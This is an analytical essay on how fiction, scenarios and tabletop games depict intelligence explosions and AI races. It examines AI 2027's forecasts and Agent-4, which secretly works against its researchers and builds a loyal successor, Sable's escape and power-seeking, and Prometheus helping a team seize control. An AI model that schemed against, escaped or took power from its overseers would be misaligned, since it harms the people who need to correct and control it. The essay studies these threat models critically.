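Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through a technological change with no single inventor. One family member, Manfred Macx, gives his inventions away. Software runs companies, people copy their minds into computers, and an economy develops that ordinary humans can't understand or compete in. The inhabitants of this economy dismantle the inner planets to make more computing hardware, while the remaining humans move to the edges of the solar system.

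Stross's depiction is closer to Hanson's view of progress than to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single project outruns the world. It also includes Forethought's chip production loop, which Stross simply assumes will keep going.

### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, first wrote in print about the "Singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He made the argument more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicting that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such an intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. It would make progress much faster and might create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter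 time scale".

Vinge saw "no reason" why machines would not create still smarter machines at ever shorter intervals, but he did not show that the intervals would keep shrinking. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would see computer hardware stop improving at its old pace because engineers could not automate the complicated work of designing it. They would have very powerful machines but no runaway self-improvement.

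In the essay, Vinge distinguished minds that only think faster from minds that think better. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living". Chan and colleagues have the same doubt about large numbers of mediocre AI researchers.

Vinge thought laws against superhuman AI would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. This holds only if nobody can verify and enforce a ban on everyone. The pause proposals of 2026 are meant to make such verification and enforcement possible.

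The prospect of superhuman minds also caused a practical problem for novelists. Vinge wrote that science fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not describe a world run by minds far beyond their own. Two of his novels leave room for human characters by keeping most of the self-improvement out of sight. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people come out of suspended time millions of years from now, find that humanity has vanished, and can only guess why. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow superhuman minds only in the outer regions of the galaxy. Researchers there wake an ancient and hostile one, but much of the story takes place where it can't follow.

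| Work | Who builds the machine | How fast it improves | Rivals | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Evolution* | Other machines, with human ideas | Days | An alien fleet | Beings of pure force |
| *The Last Question* | People, then each machine in turn | Over trillions of years | None | The last computer |
| *Colossus* | Two governments | Very fast once linked | Each other, until they join | The joined computers |
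| *Golem XIV* | The American military | Over a series of models | Other computers, but no contest | Nobody new |
| *Neuromancer* | A family company | Held back by law until two AIs merge | The Turing police | Unclear |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Researchers who revive an ancient mind | Very fast | Other superhuman minds | Nobody, after the hostile mind dies |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | One inventor | One night | None | The machine, until it undoes its work |
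| *Accelerando* | A whole economy | Decades | Countless | Minds that have outgrown humanity |
| "Crystal Nights" | A billionaire's company | Many simulated generations | Not central to the plot | The creatures, in their own universe |

### Why stories prefer one inventor and one machine

A single inventor gives readers someone to follow and blame, a sudden awakening provides a scene, and one machine provides an opponent. Several hundred small improvements at five companies provide none of these. The eleven weeks METR needed to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models would also be hard to dramatize in a film.

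The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarises four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, gives several reasons for this preference. Stories tend to be about people, and film and television need bodies on screen. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a world in which nothing goes wrong. For financial reasons, studios also choose new films partly by looking at which old ones succeeded. The *Terminator* films have therefore shaped how the public pictures AI since 1984.

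In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues studied the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020 and found that 86 showed or mentioned the people who made the AI. These films had only 116 makers in total, or about 1.3 per film, with some corporations counted as a single maker. The films presented a third of the makers as geniuses. A corporation made the AI in 32 films, but in 22 of these an individual scientist was in charge. In *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, the chief executive of a search-engine company builds the robots alone in a remote house.

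The study was about gender, and most of the 142 films are probably not about self-improvement. But it shows how a film can include a large company and still keep the lone inventor. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of engineers in science fiction films, traces the image of the scientist working alone in an isolated laboratory back to medieval alchemists.

Some serious arguments resemble these stories. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) describes a scenario, which it attributes to Bostrom and others, in which someone writes a seed AI on an ordinary computer. The program reads every book, improves itself within minutes or days and disables all competing projects. The paper questions whether a single system could start an explosion, and whether it could learn so much from books without being taught by people and interacting with the world. Language models have since weakened the second objection,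 because they learn a great deal from text. But the models that can help with AI research needed enormous amounts of compute and thousands of staff, so a lone programmer with an ordinary computer now looks much less plausible.

The resemblance does not prove that Bostrom got the idea from fiction, since he had a separate argument for small projects and also considered large ones. Vinge's essay shows a novelist's influence more clearly. He imagines the decisive moment as a scene, with surprised researchers who had only been "tweaking some parameters".

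Fiction may also affect forecasts indirectly. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. Many of those experts may have absorbed the same ideas, so the surveys may not have been independent evidence. The suspicion is reasonable, but the paper infers this influence from how common such thinking was in the field. Testing it would require asking forecasters what they had read and comparing their answers.

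Films have also changed the popular meaning of "singularity". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues against using the word as a synonym for robot uprisings, since serious writers worry more about AI systems that are indifferent to people than ones that hate them. People who expect a hostile machine might overlook a company that had quietly doubled the speed of its research.

### Chiang's objection

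The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also wrote some of the best-known criticism of the intelligence explosion, in his 2021 *New Yorker* article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his conclusion that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" its hidden assumptions. One assumption is that a system intelligent enough to do a task can also improve its own ability to do it. Chiang's counterexample is the self-optimising compiler, which Yudkowsky had also used in 2008.

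According to *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay written in reply to Chiang, he thinks that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, but individuals do not. Very clever people use writing, mathematics and instruments that many others developed, and add a little for the next generation, but they do not make themselves cleverer and cleverer. On this view, there is no more reason to expect runaway improvement from one brilliant program working on its own code than from one brilliant person.

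The best reply accepts this premise but holds that a company running millions of AI researchers is much more like a civilisation than an individual. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post, makes this point in response to a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet. It argues that even a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. The post adds that scientific advances already lead to further advances, since quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computers help physicists run simulations.

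The reply shows that AI could greatly accelerate research without any single system becoming a genius, but not that the acceleration would continue. According to the post, scientific progress has been speeding up, but the steady economic growth that Jones set out to explain is a reason to doubt this. A simulated civilisation would also need chips for its experiments.

By December 2026 the title of Chiang's essay was wrong in the broad sense, because AI systems had made the training of later models cheaper and faster. His argument had held up better, since the improvements came from organisations in which AI systems worked alongside thousands of people, and nobody had demonstrated self-sustaining acceleration. If companies automate the remaining human work, the disagreement will be about whether a population of AI systems can do what Chiang thinks only a civilisation can.

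Chiang also told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it against people. The nine stories in the table offer little insight into that fear. Machines take over in several, but the company, government or inventor behind the machine never uses it to gain lasting power over everyone else.

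## Scenarios and exercises about an AI research race

A scenario starts from a fixed set of assumptions and describes one series of events, each of which could plausibly follow from the ones before. A forecast instead gives probabilities for many outcomes, so people can later check how accurate it was. A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Shell, which had used scenarios in its planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

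*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, is partly a story and partly a forecast. It has invented companies and a plot, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they aimed to predict accurately, and they attached dates and numbers to almost everything. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

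### The race in *AI 2027*

"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals in late 2025 and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China's leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind, mainly because China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government then begins merging the country's AI researchers into a single project led by DeepCent.

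AI 2027 tracks OpenBrain's feedback loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This accounts for the time that experiments take. The scenario assumes that algorithms and compute each account for about half of AI progress, so if compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast. The last column of the table applies this rule to each stage.

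| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which codes well from clear instructions | 1.5 | 1.25 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | An improved Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 times |
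| August 2027 | The same line of systems | 25 | 13 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better researcher than any human | 50 | 25.5 times |

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. By August DeepCent has cut its lag to only two months, with a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had reached in June. But OpenBrain's multiplier is now 25, so DeepCent's algorithms still improve at less than half of OpenBrain's pace, and DeepCent has only half as many chips.

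Meanwhile, fewer people know what is going on. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal and tells only the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials about it. In May the government requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people who sympathise with AI safety, partly because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Losing them hurts the company only somewhat because of automation. By June most of the remaining staff can no longer contribute usefully.

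In September, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the press. A committee of ten company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the government's trust. The successor later strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI they create kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead while it trains safer systems. The President then gives OpenBrain most of the chips of five American rivals, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, and it regains the lead. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls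 the most powerful AI.

### What the authors calculated and what they chose

The dates in "AI 2027" come largely from calculations. "AI 2027" extrapolates the growth of compute and uses a separate model to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. This puts superintelligence in December 2027. According to the scenario, the developments of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

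The multipliers depend more on judgement. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI workforce is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. In September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to ten times as much labour. That increase would raise the multiplier from 4 to about 13 under the Cobb–Douglas formula that Cotra applied to Anthropic, with equal weights for labour and experimental compute. Most of the remaining rise to 50 has to come from Agent-4's better research judgement, and there was little data on that in 2025.

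The authors chose the main events of the plot rather than calculating them: one company in front, a successful theft, a misaligned Agent-4 and a whistleblower. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. The race ending came first because it followed from what seemed most plausible to them, and they added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. The two endings differ by two votes on a committee they invented, so they don't show that the real chance of disaster is about even or that it depends on a single meeting.

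### The dispute over the forecasting model

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model came from a blogger who writes as titotal. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *The practical value of flawed models* explains that the model assigns about a 40 per cent probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years wherever it starts.

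If the first doubling of the time horizon took five months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit within 50 months, whether AI systems could do one-minute or one-hour tasks at the start. The predicted date therefore barely depends on what they can do today. Titotal also found places where the code did not match the written explanation.

The authors accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but still considered it the least bad one available. In July 2025 they pushed its median date back by a year and a half. They later found they had also drawn one published curve wrongly.

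Their personal forecasts have moved both later and earlier. They had called 2027 the most likely single year for AI with general human-level abilities, though their medians were somewhat later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* notes that Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Both moved their forecasts earlier that spring, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

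FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had adapted the scenario's models before publication and predicted later dates, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The authors deserve credit for publishing their revisions, but the exact dates deserve little confidence because they have shifted by a year or more within a few months.

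### How the dates compare with events

When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. AI's uplift to research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. According to a comment from their side on Second Thoughts, they had changed their minds more about the level of uplift than about how fast it was rising.

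By late 2026, the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly caught up with the scenario. If AI caused all of the doubling in pace that METR estimated there, the scenario's rule implies a multiplier of 3, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone would have raised the pace only 1.7-fold, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.4. Even METR's low estimate of a 1.3-fold pace implies a multiplier slightly higher than OpenBrain's in early 2026.

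But the real acceleration happened with AI agents that were less capable researchers than those in the scenario. Agent-2 has better research judgement than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists, and the agents in the Kirgis study did not come close to that level. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up. Anthropic may therefore have reached the multiplier on time by a different route, with people still supplying most of the judgement.

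The financial forecasts in AI 2027 were fairly accurate. The scenario has its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, reaching annualized revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, somewhat less than OpenAI committed to spend.

*AI 2027* was less accurate about how the race would be structured. Its authors' February grading put the top American company's lead at zero to two months, and the best models of two companies were roughly tied in November. China's lag was close to the scenario's six months, but its developers had not merged into one secretive project, and several were competing companies that published their models. In September 2026, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace. Nothing similar happens in the scenario, where the companies falling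 behind ask for rules to slow the leader.

AI Futures Project has itself explored the first of these errors in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind. A month can still matter a great deal at that speed. In September 2027 of the original scenario, a company one month behind would have a multiplier of 25 instead of 50.

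### How many projects, how far apart and how leaky

Scenarios about the same technology end very differently, partly because they rest on different assumptions about competition. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with an extreme case, in which a secret group inside a company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that redesigns itself several times in a single day. The team uses it to earn money from online piecework, then from films and new technology, and eventually takes control of the world. The plot works only if no rival is close and no one reveals the project. An AI project with thousands of staff and rented data centres would be much harder to hide.

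Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) assumes almost the opposite about secrecy. It argues that American companies were so poorly protected that China could steal their most important discoveries. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the leading effort by 2027 or 2028, and thought it would matter a great deal whether the United States was one or two years ahead by then or only one or two months. A two-year scorecard on *Situational Awareness* from mid-2026 found growing national-security involvement but no formal government project, and marked the prediction as open.

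Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable escapes and secretly works to gain power for itself, and its escape matters more than any leak of secrets to a rival. Other companies are developing AI too, but which one is ahead makes little difference, because none of them can control what it builds. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration of how humanity could lose and do not claim to predict the details.

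Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive race. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, which they expect to take decades. They also think it is infeasible to stop methods and models from spreading, so many organisations would have similar AI and a short technical lead would bring little power. Their argument is good for hospitals, courts and factories but weaker for AI companies, which have adopted their own tools very quickly, as the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes shows.

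In 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls but today's AI spreads, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. In the second, people still set the direction of research but AI makes them ever more productive, so 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly they find more efficient algorithms. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and that the evidence probably points to the second. It does not say how many developers each future would have or how far apart they would be, so the three futures cannot show whether one company would widen its lead over the others.

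| Scenario | Projects that matter | Size of the lead | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | One secret team | No close rival | None |
| *Situational Awareness* | One American state-led project, and China | Months to two years, depending on security | High unless the government stops it |
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain and DeepCent, with weaker American rivals | 3–9 months at home, about 2–6 over China | Regular spying and one stolen model |
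| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Several companies, but one AI | Enough for Sable to act first | The AI escapes |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Many | Small and of little importance | High |
| Anthropic's three futures | Not specified | Not specified | Wide diffusion in the first, otherwise not specified |

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, describes a hoped-for future in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Each government would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites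 it could inspect. If China has a tenth of the world's AI chips, its chips at other sites would be at most 0.15 per cent of the world total, too few to win a race unless Chinese researchers found a far more efficient method. Leakage would also be less dangerous to the leader, because neither side would be trying to get far ahead.

### What players do in tabletop races

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. Unlike in a written scenario, no single author controls all the characters. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises.

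The largest published set of exercises comes from the game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Four teams represent two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to fund, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

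Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so the game rarely had a single winner. Spying was widespread, and the theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which was difficult because players often deceived one another. Many players resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future.

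These results are weak evidence about a real race. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew a good deal about AI, and in at least 25 games more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The rules may also favour a tie, because all the teams advance through the same levels of technology. The game left out start-ups except as occasional shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups were producing the best AI systems.

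Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. People who expect a race may play as if they were in one, and players learn from the start that they are in one. Players who had spent the whole game developing AI were often surprised to learn at the end that someone had stolen it. That finding is more useful, because real companies can avoid the same mistake.

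RAND has run a shorter exercise about a crisis rather than a race. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, each with 10 to 16 players in the roles of senior US security officials. The players faced a huge cyberattack and learned only in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Before that, they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In a close race, a government could therefore retaliate against its rival for an attack that no person had ordered. Four sessions are too few to show how likely this is, but they give officials a reason to work out before a crisis how they would identify the attacker.

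### Vivid detail and probability

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written, because one more thing has to happen, but detail often makes a scenario more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though a suspension that follows an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

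In the same way, a reader of *AI 2027* who finds each step plausible might easily think the whole story is likely. Suppose a single company keeps a clear lead, China steals its model, the company's best system turns out to be misaligned, someone leaks the evidence, and a committee votes to carry on. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent.

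A scenario's ending can be likely even if the story leading to it is unlikely. The race ending does not depend on a theft or a whistleblower, since a company could lose control of its AI without either. Readers can judge how worried to be by setting aside the details that the ending does not depend on and estimating how probable the rest is. Refuting the theft therefore does not refute the danger, and the theft is not evidence for the danger either.

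In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who didn't notice the date could have taken it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. This record is impressive and a good reason to take the sequel, *AI 2027*, seriously. But it is easy to read too much into it, because people remember the scenarios that came close and forget the rest, and because those four years did not include an intelligence explosion.

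Scenarios are more useful for testing plans than for estimating probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* recommends that policymakers test each policy against several futures. A law requiring companies to report their internal models would help in *AI 2027*, where the most capable systems stay secret for months. It would do little against Tegmark's Omega Team, which would not report. In the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would bring smaller benefits but also impose little burden. A legislator who compared these cases might keep the law and add a way to find undeclared large data centres.
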